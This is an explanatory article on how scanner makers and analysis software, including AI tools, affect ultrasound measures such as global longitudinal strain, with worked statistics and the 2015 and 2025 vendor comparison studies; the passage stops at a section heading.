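# Vendor dependence of clinical imaging measures, and how to judge whether an AI biomarker is vendor-independent

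## Imaging measures, scanner makers and the meanings of "vendor-independent"

Doctors increasingly act on numbers that software computes from medical images, such as the stiffness of a liver, the amount of fat in it, or how far the heart muscle shortens with each beat. Each number depends not only on the patient but also on the scanner that took the image and the program that analysed it. Companies build these differently, so the same patient can get different results on different companies' equipment. This is called vendor dependence, where the vendor is the company that makes the scanner or the analysis software. Sellers of newer analysis programs, many of which use machine learning, advertise them as "vendor-neutral", "vendor-agnostic" or "vendor-independent". These terms are used for several different claims, some much stronger than others.

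In a hypothetical case, a woman is about to start chemotherapy with an anthracycline, a type of cancer drug that can damage the heart. Before treatment, a sonographer measures her global longitudinal strain (GLS) at 20%, meaning that the wall of her left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, shortens lengthwise by 20% during a beat. (Cardiologists often write −20% because the wall gets shorter, but positive numbers are easier to compare.) Three months later, another clinic scans her on a different company's machine and gets 17%.

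That is a relative fall of 15%. *Clinical Applications of Strain Echocardiography* (Thomas, Edvardsen and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American and European societies for heart imaging, counts a fall of this size during chemotherapy as early heart damage and illustrates it with almost the same figures. Under the statement, heart-protecting drugs are reasonable to consider once the fall exceeds 12%, so she qualifies if the fall reflects a change in her heart.

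If the second machine reads 2 percentage points lower than the first in everybody, her heart has lost only 1 point, and there is little to treat. If it reads 2 points higher, she has lost 5 points, a quarter of her starting value, and is worse off than the 17% suggests. Her two readings are equally consistent with both possibilities, so her cardiologist needs to know how the two machines compare when they scan the same people.

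### What the numbers are, and who makes the equipment

GLS is an imaging biomarker, a number or category that comes from an image and indicates a state of health or disease. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines biomarkers in general as characteristics measured as indicators of normal biology, disease or response to treatment. The definition expressly includes characteristics seen on scans and excludes how a patient feels, functions or survives.

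Some specialists use a narrower definition. Kessler, Barnhart and colleagues (2014) wrote *The emerging science of quantitative imaging biomarkers terminology and definitions* for the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, which the Radiological Society of North America founded in 2007 to get scanners treated as measuring instruments. The paper reserves "quantitative imaging biomarker" for measures in which the difference between two values is meaningful. Tumour volume qualifies because 1.5 cm³ is 1 cm³ more than 0.5 cm³. The four grades of breast density on a mammogram do not, because we can't say that the step from grade 1 to grade 2 equals the step from grade 3 to grade 4. A change of scanner can affect either kind of measure, but with grades the effect shows only when it moves a patient into a different grade.

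An AI biomarker is an imaging biomarker computed by a machine-learned model, a program that derived its rules from examples. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, a framework by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues from the European Society for Medical Oncology, sorts these biomarkers by their relation to existing measures. In the first group, the model automates a measurement that experts already make from the same data. In the second, it estimates a known marker indirectly, for example a gene mutation from an ordinary tissue slide. In the third, the measure is new, because developers train the model directly on what later happened to patients and no older measurement corresponds to its output. These categories were made for cancer, but they also apply to ultrasound and matter a good deal there. When a model that automates GLS gives different answers on two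 scanners, an expert can measure GLS by hand to see which answer is off, but this check isn't possible for a wholly new score.

Researchers disagree about whether a score of that kind is a biomarker. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, holds that a model's risk estimate is not automatically a biomarker, and Kessler and colleagues exclude any score that expresses risk without representing an underlying biological quantity. Aldea and colleagues include such scores. The name matters little for vendor dependence, since a risk score can change with the scanner just as a strain value can.

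GE, Philips, Siemens and Canon all make heart ultrasound machines. Scanner makers usually supply analysis software too, some of it vendor-specific, meaning it reads only that maker's images. Other companies sell only analysis software. The paper *Comparison of strain parameters in dyssynchronous heart failure* compares GE's EchoPAC and Philips' QLAB with a package from the software firm TomTec.

Scanner makers and software companies have become hard to separate. Philips bought TomTec in 2017, and according to AuntMinnie's *Philips to launch echocardiography software at ACC 2022*, a "vendor-neutral" platform built on TomTec's software then replaced QLAB. In April 2026 Canon Medical Systems USA (2026) announced that it would resell the AI software of a separate company, Us2.ai, alongside its own Aplio scanners. Us2.ai also offers its program through online marketplaces, the hospital's image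 archive and the cloud, according to its *AI Echo, Plugged Into the Workflow You Already Run*. Readers can therefore infer very little from a program's ownership about whether its results agree across scanners.

The vendor's name is also too broad a label for what produces the number. One vendor sells many models, and each model takes several probes, runs at many settings and receives software updates. "Device" here means one scanner model with its probe, settings and software version. *Concept, status summary, and outlook* (Sullivan, Wahl and colleagues, 2023), a review of the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance's work, sets requirements for the scanner, the software that forms the image, the analysis tool, and the technologists, physicists and doctors involved. If a measurement differs between two clinics, any of these may be the cause.

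### Bias, repeatability, reproducibility and limits of agreement

Bias is an average difference, but the literature uses the word for two different comparisons. Kessler and colleagues reserve it for the difference between a device's average reading and the true value. If a test object that truly shortens by 20% reads 19% on average, the bias is −1 percentage point. In patients, though, the true value is usually unknown, and Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, use "bias" for the average difference between two methods, neither of which has to be correct. If three patients measure 20, 18 and 16 on machine A and 18, 16 and 14 on machine B, then B has a bias of −2 points relative to A. Either usage is sound as long as the writer states what the readings are compared with.

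Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same operator measures the same patient on the same device within a short time. For example, a sonographer scans a patient twice within ten minutes on one machine and gets 20.0% and 19.4%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. If 95% of such pairs across many patients differ by no more than 1.5 points, the repeatability coefficient (RC) is 1.5 points.

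Reproducibility is how closely measurements agree when the device, the operator or the site changes. The same patient might then get 18.1% on another company's machine, 1.9 points below her first reading. If 95% of such pairs differ by no more than 3.5 points, the reproducibility coefficient (RDC) is 3.5 points. With these invented numbers, a 3-point fall in the chemotherapy patient's readings on one machine is twice the RC and very probably real. If the readings came from two different machines, the same fall would be within the RDC, so it could easily occur even if her heart had not changed.

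Limits of agreement describe individual patients by giving the range that contains about 95% of the differences between two methods. If machine B reads 0.5 points below A on average, and the differences have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.5 points, the limits lie two standard deviations either side of the average, at −3.5 and +2.5 points. In Bland and Altman's example, 17 people blew into two kinds of meter that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The meters differed by only 2 litres per minute on average, but the limits of agreement extended nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction, far too wide for clinical use.

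A small bias can therefore hide large disagreements that cancel out in the average. Suppose three patients measure 20, 18 and 16 on machine A and 17, 18 and 19 on machine B. The bias is zero, but B reverses the order of the patients. If the same pattern appears when the sonographer repeats every scan, it is a patient-by-device interaction, a difference between devices that varies from patient to patient, and no fixed correction will remove it. The repeat scans are essential because a machine whose readings of the same patient vary widely between scans will agree poorly with any other machine, even a perfect one, and in single scans that variation can look like an interaction.

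### What a difference between machines does to patients and trials

The harm a given difference does depends on how doctors use the number. A constant bias matters little if a patient is always followed up on the same machine. If machine B always reads 2 points low, the chemotherapy patient's reading falls from 18% to 15% instead of from 20% to 17%. That is a relative fall of 17% instead of 15%, and her doctor reaches the same decision. The bias becomes a problem when she changes machines, which can happen when patients move house, a hospital replaces its equipment, or the cancer clinic and the heart clinic buy from different companies. Thomas and colleagues advise that follow-up should ideally use the same release of the same company's software, though they accept that other vendors' software will often do "with care".

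When vendors share a cut-off, differences between them can affect even a patient who is scanned only once. Thomas and colleagues call GLS above 18% normal, below 16% abnormal and anything between borderline, so a bias of just over 2 percentage points can move a patient from normal to abnormal. Jens-Uwe Voigt, the last author of that statement, told Nölke (2026), in *Quick Dive*, that vendor differences in strain have become smaller over the years. He added that programs still differ in their default settings, with some following the inner lining of the heart wall and others its middle or full thickness, and that standardised cut-offs are still lacking.

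Trials and registries pool readings from many hospitals. *Mitigation of Variability among 3D Echocardiography-Derived Regional Strain Values* describes poor reproducibility between vendors as a fundamental obstacle to such collaboration, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half the patients in a trial are scanned on machine A and half on machine B, which reads GLS 2 points lower, and GLS varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Mixing the machines raises the variance from 6.25 to 7.25, so the trial needs about 16% more patients for the same precision unless the analysis allows for the machine. The problem is worse in a registry without randomisation, because the choice of machine can bias the result. If 70% of the treated patients but only 30% of the untreated were scanned on machine A, the treated group would look 0.8 points better even if the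 treatment did nothing.

### Four claims that share one name

In its weakest sense, "vendor-independent" means that the software opens files from several makers, which is better called "vendor-agnostic". DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, makes this possible by letting one program read recordings from competing scanners. Ultromics' *Why vendor neutrality is important for the future of AI in echocardiography* uses "vendor neutral" in this sense, for platforms that accept data from any imaging source. Philips' *Ultrasound Workspace* page offers "vendor-agnostic applications", including automated strain, and Us2.ai's *Product Brochure* calls the company's software "vendor agnostic, compatible with all echo devices". A buyer reading quickly could take that last phrase as a promise about results as well as compatibility.

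Research papers use the word in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Left atrial strain reproducibility using vendor-dependent and vendor-independent software*, ran two "vendor-independent" packages on images from a single model of GE scanner, so the label cannot have referred to agreement between different makers' scanners. When Thomas and colleagues recommend "vendor-independent software" for comparing a patient's scans from different machines, they too mean a program that can read both. This is sensible advice because using one program for both scans removes the difference between programs, though it doesn't remove any difference between the images themselves.

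A program can be compatible with a scanner maker's recordings and still measure them inaccurately. For example, a program might open recordings from makers A and B and match expert readers on A's images. But it might misidentify a bright band near the probe as heart wall on B's images, and report a GLS of 12% for healthy people whose true GLS is about 20%.

A stronger claim is that accuracy was acceptable on data from several makers. This requires comparing the output with a reference, but a single overall figure can still hide poor results on one machine. A program that classifies 94% of 900 patients correctly on machine A and 74% of 100 patients on machine B has an overall accuracy of 92%. Reporting each maker separately is better, but it can still miss a difference between machines. If developers test 500 patients on A and 500 other patients on B, and require an average error below 2 points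 on each, a program that reads 1.5 points too high on A and 1.5 too low on B passes both tests. A patient whose GLS is a steady 20% would then measure 21.5% on A and 18.5% at her next scan on B, a relative fall of 14%, which is enough to raise the question of heart drugs. The tests could not reveal this because no patient was scanned on both machines.

The chemotherapy patient needs interchangeability, which means that, for the same patient, results from any of the named devices can stand in for one another. Bland and Altman consider two methods interchangeable if differences as large as the limits of agreement would not matter clinically, and say investigators should ideally decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The equivalence margin is the largest difference between devices that the investigators declare harmless before the study begins. Of the four claims, only interchangeability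 is "vendor-independent" in the strict sense, and the claim is incomplete until it names the devices and the margin. Accuracy must still be shown separately, because a program that returned 19% for every patient on every scanner would be interchangeable but useless.

The most ambitious claim is that results will hold on devices that nobody has tested yet. This is a prediction, and it needs a different kind of evidence from a comparison of two devices. Suppose a developer scans the same 200 patients on one model from maker A and one from maker B, and 95% of the differences fall within a margin of 1.5 points that the developer set in advance. The program is interchangeable across those two devices. A year later the hospital buys a scanner from maker C, which smooths its images more heavily, and the program's results on it are 2.5 points lower. The original claim is still true, but it doesn't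 help a patient whose first scan was on A and second on C. Maker A could cause the same problem by changing the smoothing in a software update, so a scanner with new software is, for this purpose, an untested device. Ngwu accordingly lists new devices and version changes among the events that should make a hospital reassess an AI biomarker already in use.

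## Tracing where the scanner maker changes an ultrasound measurement

An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of sound into the body and picks up the echoes. Software turns the echoes into a picture and often calculates a number from it, such as a strain of 20%. The scanner's maker designs most of the steps from echo to number and discloses few of the details. The table lists these steps in order.

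| Step | Usually proprietary | What the user can set | What export loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: sends and receives sound over a band of frequencies (its bandwidth) | Pulse shape, filters | Choice of probe, frequency | The echoes' frequency content |
| Beamforming: combines the signals of the probe's elements | Weighting, corrections | Depth, focus | Each element's own signal |
| Envelope detection: extracts the strength of the echo | Little | Nothing | The phase of the wave |
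| Log compression: fits echo strengths into 256 grey levels | The exact curve | Gain, display range | Absolute echo strength |
| Speckle reduction and edge enhancement: clean up the picture | The filters | Filter strength | The unfiltered picture |
| Frame rate: how many pictures per second | How beams share pulses | Depth, width of view | Often, some of the frames |
| Scan conversion: turns beams into a grid of pixels | Interpolation method | Depth, zoom | The original beams |
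| DICOM export: saves the recording | Default settings | Frame rate, compression | Fine detail, if compression is lossy |
| Region of interest: marks the tissue to measure | Automatic outlining | The outline, sometimes the layer | The outline, unless someone saves it |
| Estimation algorithm: computes the measurement | Most of the method | Little | Intermediate results |
| Smoothing and rejection: tidy the result | Rules and thresholds | Sometimes the smoothing level | The discarded readings |

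### From echoes to grey levels

Higher frequencies show finer detail but fade faster. Soft tissue typically weakens sound by about 0.5 decibels (dB) per centimetre per megahertz, and each 20 dB loss cuts the height of the wave by a factor of ten. An echo from 10 cm deep therefore loses about 30 dB on the round trip at 3 MHz, and 50 dB at 5 MHz. A wide bandwidth allows a shorter pulse, which also sharpens the picture. Frequency and bandwidth also affect speckle, the grain that forms where echoes from many tiny structures add up or cancel out, so two probes can show different speckle in the same piece of liver.

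A probe contains a row of small elements, and an echo from any one point reaches each of them at a slightly different time. Beamforming shifts the signals so that they line up, then adds them. *Open-H-RF* (Stevens, Penninga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public collection of unprocessed ultrasound recordings, explains that the shifts are usually calculated using a sound speed of 1,540 metres per second for all tissue. The real speed is about 1,450 in fat and above 1,600 in muscle. A 20 mm layer of fat therefore appears 21.2 mm thick, and the echoes from behind it are blurred because they no longer line up exactly. If one maker corrects for this and another doesn't, their images of the same patient will differ in sharpness.

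Beamforming needs the separate signals, which clinical scanners generally don't release, so nobody can redo it from the finished picture. Even in the collection that Stevens and colleagues describe, only 2,715 of the 19,332 recordings come from living subjects, and most of the rest are simulations.

Envelope detection then keeps the signal's strength and discards its phase, the position within each wave. Some measurements use the signal from before this step. According to the primer *Quantitative ultrasound imaging of soft biological tissues*, Doppler measurements of blood flow need the phase, and stiffness measurements also work best on the early signal. Speckle tracking, which measures strain in the heart, can use the finished image, so display settings can change a strain value without changing a stiffness value.

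The strongest echoes are thousands of times stronger than the weakest, far too wide a range for a screen, so the scanner takes the logarithm. Seoni, Matrone and Meiburger (2023), in *Texture analysis of ultrasound images obtained with different beamforming techniques*, used a simple version of this step. The strongest echo becomes white (255), and anything weaker than the chosen display range becomes black (0). With a display range of R decibels, an echo d decibels below the maximum gets this grey level:

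grey level = 255 × (R − d) / R

An echo 20 dB below the maximum becomes grey level 170 with a 60 dB range and 153 with a 50 dB range. A measure based on average brightness therefore falls by 10%, even though the tissue is the same. Contrast also increases. A neighbouring echo 26 dB below the maximum becomes about 145 with the 60 dB range and 122 with the 50 dB range, so the gap between the two pixels grows from about 26 grey levels to 31.

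Whether a texture measure changes depends on how it works. One that records only which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter gives the same result at both settings, unless the echoes are so weak that the narrower range turns both pixels black. Seoni and colleagues computed 52 features, most of them based on patterns between pixels, and found no significant differences between seven display ranges from 55 to 85 dB. Textures did differ clearly between six beamforming methods. The images came from test objects and the leg muscles of healthy volunteers, 17 in all, so the study could easily have missed small effects of the display range. It also didn't test a 50 dB range.

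Could an analyst simply undo the compression? Smith and Raza (2026), in *Compression Hurts, Pooling Helps*, calculated how well this can work for uniform tissue. They write the grey level Z as

Z = a · log(bY + c) + d

where Y is the strength of the echo, and a, b, c and d depend on the scanner and its settings. If Y doubles and b halves, Z stays the same. No number of pixels can therefore reveal the absolute strength of an echo unless the analyst knows the settings. Ratios can survive, so a comparison of liver with kidney in one image is safer than the brightness of the liver alone, provided that both have had the same gain and processing.

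Even relative strength is hard to estimate when the contrast setting, a, is unknown. Smith and Raza found that, for a single image patch, the lowest achievable variance is at least 35 times the variance with a known setting. Combining M patches that share the same settings reduces this factor to about 1 + 34/M at best, so it takes at least 340 patches to come within 10% of the known-setting variance. Researchers can seldom look up the settings, because makers' documentation usually omits key details and the scanner doesn't store the settings with the scan.

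The scanner also filters the picture before saving it. *Compressed Ultrasound Imaging* (2021) lists contrast adjustment and edge enhancement among the steps before storage. A filter that smooths away speckle can make an organ's border easier to see but remove some of the pattern that a tracking program needs.

*Reproducibility of radiomics features from ultrasound images* (2022) gives a rough idea of the combined effect, using 5,253 image features computed from scans of a standard test object on three machines. Only 43% of the features were reproducible between machines. Changing the gain, focus and frequency on a single machine had at least as large an effect, leaving 37% to 39% reproducible. If a study compares two makers without controlling these settings, differences that seem to come from the maker could come from the operator's choices instead.

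### Frames, pixels and files

A scanner usually has to wait for the echoes of one pulse before it sends the next. Echoes from a depth of 15 cm take about 0.195 milliseconds to return, so a picture made of 100 beams takes 19.5 milliseconds, which limits the scanner to about 51 frames per second. Using fewer beams is faster but makes the picture coarser. The scanner can also form several beams from each pulse, and *Efficient B-mode Ultrasound Image Reconstruction from Sub-sampled RF Data using Deep Learning* (2017) describes schemes with four and eight. Forming four beams per pulse would raise the limit to about 205 frames per second. Two scanners can therefore produce quite different pictures at the same frame rate.

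Scan conversion then fits the fan of beams onto a rectangular grid, whose size varies. *An optimisation-based iterative approach for speckle tracking echocardiography* (Azarmehr, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used simulated heart recordings in the style of seven makers. The Samsung-style images measured 381 by 483 pixels and the Siemens-style ones 617 by 736. If the shorter side of each showed 16 cm of the patient, a tracking block 11 pixels wide would cover 4.6 mm of tissue in the Samsung-style image and 2.9 mm in the Siemens-style one. Framing also affects trained models. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues, 2026) reports that cropping and resizing all the images in the same way improved several poor results on unfamiliar datasets.

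Exporting an ultrasound recording can discard much of what the scanner captured. Leitman, Tyomkin and Beeri (2022) drew on a survey of ten major Israeli hospitals in *Pitfalls of Echocardiographic Image Perception*. Scanners typically record the heart at 40 to 90 frames per second, but most export at 30 and use JPEG compression, which permanently removes detail. In one case in the paper, compression exaggerated a swirl of blood so much that it looked like a possible clot. Scanners also offer lossless storage, but hospitals underuse it.

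If the heart's contraction lasts 300 milliseconds, a recording at 56 frames per second contains about 17 frames of it, and one at 30 frames per second contains only 9. If a point on the heart wall moves 15 mm in that time, it moves about 0.9 mm between frames in the faster recording and 1.7 mm in the slower one. The larger step makes a tracking program more likely to match the wrong patch of speckle. Azarmehr and colleagues found that a standard tracker's errors of this kind were largest when the wall was moving fastest. The slower recording can also miss a brief peak, because its frames are 33 milliseconds apart.

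Archived scans often have low frame rates. Emerek, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *The Association of a classical left bundle Branch Block Contraction Pattern*, analysed stored scans of 283 patients with heart failure, and 56% of the scans were recorded at 30 frames per second or fewer. Measuring GLS accurately requires at least about 25 frames per beat, and a scan at 30 frames per second captures fewer than that when the heart beats faster than 72 times a minute. Nearly a third of the patients had fewer than 25 frames per beat.

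Evidence on faster recording is mixed. *Speckle-Tracking Echocardiography with Novel Imaging Technique of Higher Frame Rate* reports significantly higher strain at about 190 frames per second than at about 50. *Feasibility, Reproducibility, and Agreement between Different Speckle Tracking Echocardiographic Techniques* found no evidence that frame rate explained disagreements between methods, and argues that extra frames beyond a certain minimum may not help because they reduce spatial detail. The two findings may not conflict, since a jump from 50 to 190 is much larger than the usual variation between routine scans. Neither finding shows that 9 frames per contraction is enough.

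### From the picture to the number

After the image is made, a person or software marks the tissue to measure. The program then applies its algorithm, which outsiders often can't inspect. *Comparison of strain parameters in dyssynchronous heart failure* describes the method in Philips' QLAB as unknown, but probably based on the full thickness of the heart wall.

Smoothing reduces measurement errors but can also hide disease. If three neighbouring segments of the heart wall shorten by 20%, 8% and 20%, averaging each with its neighbours raises the middle one to 16%, which makes the weak spot look much milder. *Echocardiographic quantification of myocardial function using tissue deformation imaging* describes this trade-off in real software, where heavier smoothing reduces the influence of artefacts but makes small diseased areas harder to detect.

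The rules a program uses to reject badly tracked segments can change a result just as much. Suppose five segments in one view measure 20% and a sixth measures 8%. A program that averages all six reports 18%. Another program rejects the sixth segment as badly tracked and reports 20%. The first result is right if the segment is diseased and the second if the tracking failed, but a doctor who sees only the final number can't tell which happened.

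### Acquisition effects and analysis effects

Differences between devices can arise during acquisition or analysis. Acquisition effects come from the probe, settings, image processing and export, all before the measuring program opens the recording. Analysis effects come from the program itself, including its region of interest and rejection rules. To isolate analysis effects, researchers can run the same recordings through several programs. *Speckle tracking echocardiographically-based analysis of ventricular strain in children* did this and found that two versions of QLAB differed in how well they tracked, probably because only the newer one let users adjust the outline of the heart wall. To study acquisition effects, researchers scan the same patients on several machines and analyze all the recordings with one program. They also repeat scans to measure how much readings vary even when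 the machine stays the same.

The review *Myocardial Strain in Perioperative Medicine* attributes the remaining differences in strain between vendors to proprietary tracking and post-processing. Simulations by Azarmehr and colleagues suggest that the images also matter. With identical settings, a standard tracker misjudged GLS in healthy hearts by an average of 0.4 percentage points on Siemens-style images, but by about 6 points on those in the style of GE, Samsung and Esaote. When the researchers added a penalty for blocks that moved differently from their neighbours, the average error fell to 1.2 points or less for all seven makers. The size of an acquisition effect can therefore depend on the analysis, so one can't always separate the scanner's share of a difference from the software's. These figures can't be used to rank the companies' products, because the images were simulated and the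 trackers were research programs.

Many comparisons unintentionally mix differences between programs with differences between image files. A vendor's own program can often read its scanner's original files, while an independent program has to use the DICOM export. In 33 patients whose scans Emerek and colleagues could analyse both ways, the two programs agreed on the pattern of contraction in 88%. The algorithms might have caused the disagreements, but so might the lower frame rate and compression of the exported files. Running the independent program on both full-rate and 30-frame-per-second exports of the same scans would help show how much the frame rate contributed.

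Using raw data removes only the differences between makers that arise after the scanner saves the data. That point varies, because "raw data" can mean the signals from each element, the combined signal after beamforming, or a maker's own files with all their frames. With the beamformed signal, for example, researchers can apply one compression curve to recordings from every scanner and skip the makers' display filters and export settings. But they can't recover frequencies that the probe never sent or frames that the scanner never took.

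Using raw data does not remove differences caused by the analysis software. Two programs that receive identical signals can still outline different tissue, smooth by different amounts and reject different readings. Establishing agreement would require using the same method in both programs or showing by test that the two methods give sufficiently similar results.

### What to record about a device

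Missing records can make a vendor effect impossible to study later. Elyasi and colleagues had six collections of heart scans but couldn't reliably separate the effect of the manufacturer from other differences between collections, partly because too few images carried reliable vendor information. Anyone who collects images for a comparison should note the following for each scan:

- **Scanner:** maker, model and software version.
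- **Probe:** model and the frequency in use.
- **Preset:** its name and any changes to depth, focus, gain, display range or filters.
- **Export:** file format, compression, pixel size, and frame rate before and after export.
- **Analysis:** program and version, region of interest, smoothing level and any rejected readings.

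## Comparing heart strain across scanners and software

Two medical societies and the makers of heart ultrasound equipment have worked since 2010 to reduce the differences in strain values between companies' products. Researchers have twice tested the results by scanning the same people on different companies' machines. Few ultrasound measures have had this much attention, so strain is a fair guide to what cooperation between companies can fix.

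Strain is a change in length divided by the starting length:

strain = (L − L0) / L0

L0 is the length at end-diastole, when the ventricle is full and about to contract, and L is the length at a later moment. If a line along the heart wall measures 100 mm at end-diastole and 80 mm at the end of the contraction, the strain is (80 − 100) / 100 = −20%, or 20% as a positive number. To measure GLS, a sonographer usually records the left ventricle from three angles with the probe near the ventricle's tip (the apex), and the software averages the three results.

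### How software follows the heart wall

Each patch of heart muscle has its own pattern of speckle, which changes little from one frame to the next. A speckle-tracking program takes a small block of pixels from one frame and searches nearby in the next frame for the best match. A simple way to score a match is to add up the differences in grey level. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have grey levels of 40, 90 and 60. In the next frame, the same position has levels of 10, 42 and 88, and the position one pixel to the right has 42, 88 and 61. The differences add up to 106 for the first position and 5 for the second, so the program records a move of one pixel to the right. It repeats this for many blocks along the wall and for every frame. The distances between the blocks then give L.

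The speckle pattern changes, however, when muscle moves out of the image plane or turns relative to the sound beam (Voigt, Pedrizzetti and colleagues, 2015, *Definitions for a Common Standard for 2D Speckle Tracking Echocardiography*). Small errors can then add up over a heartbeat. If the measured length of a 100 mm wall is off by another 0.02 mm in each frame, it will be off by about 1.1 mm after 56 frames, and a wall that has returned to its starting length will seem to have a strain of about 1%.

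Many programs correct this drift by forcing the strain back to zero at the end of each beat. This works well for a small, steady error, but it can also hide failed tracking. Voigt and colleagues therefore want programs to notify users of the correction and let them switch it off.

### Why programs disagree about the same heart

Even with perfect tracking, two programs can give different strain values because they measure different parts of the heart wall. One may follow the inner lining (endocardial strain), while another follows a line halfway through the wall (mid-wall strain) or averages over its whole thickness (full-wall strain). Heart muscle thickens as it shortens, which pushes the inner lining further inward than the midline. If the outline of the inner lining shrinks from 190 mm to 152 mm and the midline from 205 mm to 168 mm, endocardial strain is 20% and mid-wall strain is 18%.

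The placement of the region of interest also affects measured strain. A region that is too wide includes the pericardium, the sac around the heart, which makes the measured strain too low. Strain comes out too high when the region is too narrow in a heart with thick walls, because it then covers mainly the inner layer. Voigt and colleagues found that default regions differed between generations of software, so a user who accepts the default may get a different strain value after an upgrade.

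Programs also disagree because they measure strain at different times. End-systole, the end of the contraction, is when the aortic valve closes, but diseased muscle often keeps shortening after that. If a wall has shortened by 18% when the valve closes and reaches 20% shortly after, a program that reports end-systolic strain gives 18%, and one that reports the peak over the whole beat gives 20%. The starting point has a smaller effect. A program that sets L0 slightly late, when the wall has already shortened from 100 mm to 99 mm, gives 19.2% instead of 20%.

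Programs can also combine the same measurements differently. Suppose half of the wall reaches its peak shortening of 20% while the other half is at 14%, and a moment later the two halves have swapped. Averaging the two peaks gives 20%, although the wall as a whole shortened by only 17% at both moments. The strain formula can vary too. If a wall shortens from 100 mm to 80 mm, dividing the change by the original length gives 20%. "Natural" strain, which compares each length with the one just before it, gives ln(80/100), a magnitude of 22.3%.

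Smoothing may matter less than expected, at least in some programs. In *Speckle tracking echocardiographically-based analysis of ventricular strain in children*, three smoothness settings in one version of Philips' QLAB gave similar strain values, although Voigt and colleagues called users' smoothing settings an important source of variation on a single machine. The setting is also only part of the smoothing a program does.

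### The task force and its first comparison

By about 2010, doctors were using speckle tracking widely enough to notice that different vendors' results often disagreed. The European Association of Cardiovascular Imaging and the American Society of Echocardiography invited the companies to form a joint task force, which first met in Copenhagen that year. The task force's 2015 paper of definitions (Voigt et al.) had authors from nine companies, including GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba.

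The definitions settled several of the disagreements above. Under them, speckle-tracking programs should use the ordinary strain formula and report end-systolic strain by default. They should calculate global strain from the length of the whole line, or in a mathematically equivalent way, which rules out averaging peaks that occur at different times. But the task force saw too little evidence to choose a layer, so it asked only that each program report which one it measures. It also left the tracking methods to the companies. So two programs could follow every definition and still differ by 2 percentage points on the same heart.

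The task force published its first head-to-head comparison in the same year (Farsalinos, Daraban and colleagues, 2015, *Head-to-Head Comparison of Global Longitudinal Strain Measurements among Nine Different Vendors*). The researchers scanned 62 volunteers on machines from seven makers, and each volunteer had the same sonographer for every machine. They used the seven makers' own software and two packages from software companies, and compared endocardial strain because it was the only kind that all nine could provide.

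Average GLS ranged from 18.0% to 21.5%, and the largest average difference between two vendors was 3.7 percentage points. For a patient with a GLS of 20%, that is a relative difference of 18%, more than the 15% fall that counts as early heart damage during chemotherapy. When the same observer repeated a measurement with the same package, GLS typically changed by only 5% to 7% of its value, which made it more repeatable than ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The main problem in 2015 was therefore that some packages gave higher results than others, even though each was fairly consistent.

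Companies can reduce a bias of that kind by adjusting their software, and some did. *Improvement in Strain Concordance between Two Major Vendors after the Strain Standardization* reports that GLS values from two leading makers agreed better after the task force began its work. By then, the variation between the two was similar to that of ejection fraction.

### The 2025 follow-up

Balinisteanu, Duchenne and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer equipment in *Vendor differences in 2D-speckle tracking global longitudinal strain* (2025). In one week of April 2023, they set up machines from GE, Philips, Canon, Siemens, Fujifilm and Esaote in a single room. Of the 62 participants, 49 had had a heart attack within about three years, and the other 13 were healthy volunteers replacing patients who had dropped out. Ejection fractions ranged from 30% (clearly reduced) to 68% (normal).

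Each person went from machine to machine in random order, and one experienced sonographer did all six scans. Blood pressure, which can affect strain, rose by about 4% during the sessions, so a fixed order would have meant always using the same machine last, when pressure was higher. Specialists from the companies adjusted the settings on their own machines. The sonographer recorded the heart once, got up and walked around for about a minute, then recorded it again. A single cardiologist analysed the recordings with nine software packages. Esaote's own program was not included because the company withdrew after software problems.

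Five of the nine were current, semi-automated packages approved for clinical use: those of GE, Philips, Canon and Fujifilm, and Caas Qardia from the software company Pie Medical Imaging. In a semi-automated package, a person checks and corrects the program's results. Among these five, the average maximum bias was only 0.6 percentage points. The table gives the bias for pairs of these packages, calculated as the first package's reading minus the second's, in percentage points, with the limits of agreement in brackets.

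| Packages | Endocardial | Mid-/full-wall |
|---|---|---|
| GE − Canon | 0.2 (−3.7 to 4.2) | 0.5 (−3.1 to 4.1) |
| GE − Fujifilm | 0.4 (−2.8 to 3.6) | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.1) |
| Philips − GE | −0.1 (−4.0 to 3.9) | −0.5 (−4.4 to 3.3) |
| Philips − Canon | 0.2 (−4.7 to 5.1) | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.4) |
| Philips − Fujifilm | 0.1 (−4.3 to 4.5) | 0.3 (−3.6 to 4.2) |
| Fujifilm − Canon | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.0) | −0.5 (−4.1 to 3.2) |
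| GE − Caas Qardia | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) | Not available |

The biases are small, but the limits of agreement are wide. Philips and Canon had the same average mid-/full-wall strain, yet their readings of an individual patient could easily differ by 4 points in either direction. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between scans, since each machine made its own recordings. GE and Caas Qardia, the only pair that analysed recordings from the same machine, had the narrowest limits in the table.

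Average strain differed more between layers than among these five companies. Across the companies, endocardial strain averaged 17.4% and mid-/full-wall strain averaged 15.5%, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Under the cut-offs in the 2025 consensus statement by Thomas and colleagues, 17.4% is borderline and 15.5% is abnormal. A hospital's averages may therefore shift less if it switches company but measures the same layer than if it keeps its software but changes the layer.

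Across all nine packages, the largest average difference was 1.9 points for endocardial strain and 4.9 for mid-/full-wall strain. The 4.9-point gap was between an older Siemens program and the fully automated AI package from Us2.ai. The first comparison didn't include mid-/full-wall strain, so this gap is not evidence that agreement has worsened. For endocardial strain, the largest difference fell from 3.7 points to 1.9, or to 0.4 among the five current packages. This is good evidence that measurements have converged, although the two studies involved different patients and partly different companies.

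### How far the 2025 result reaches

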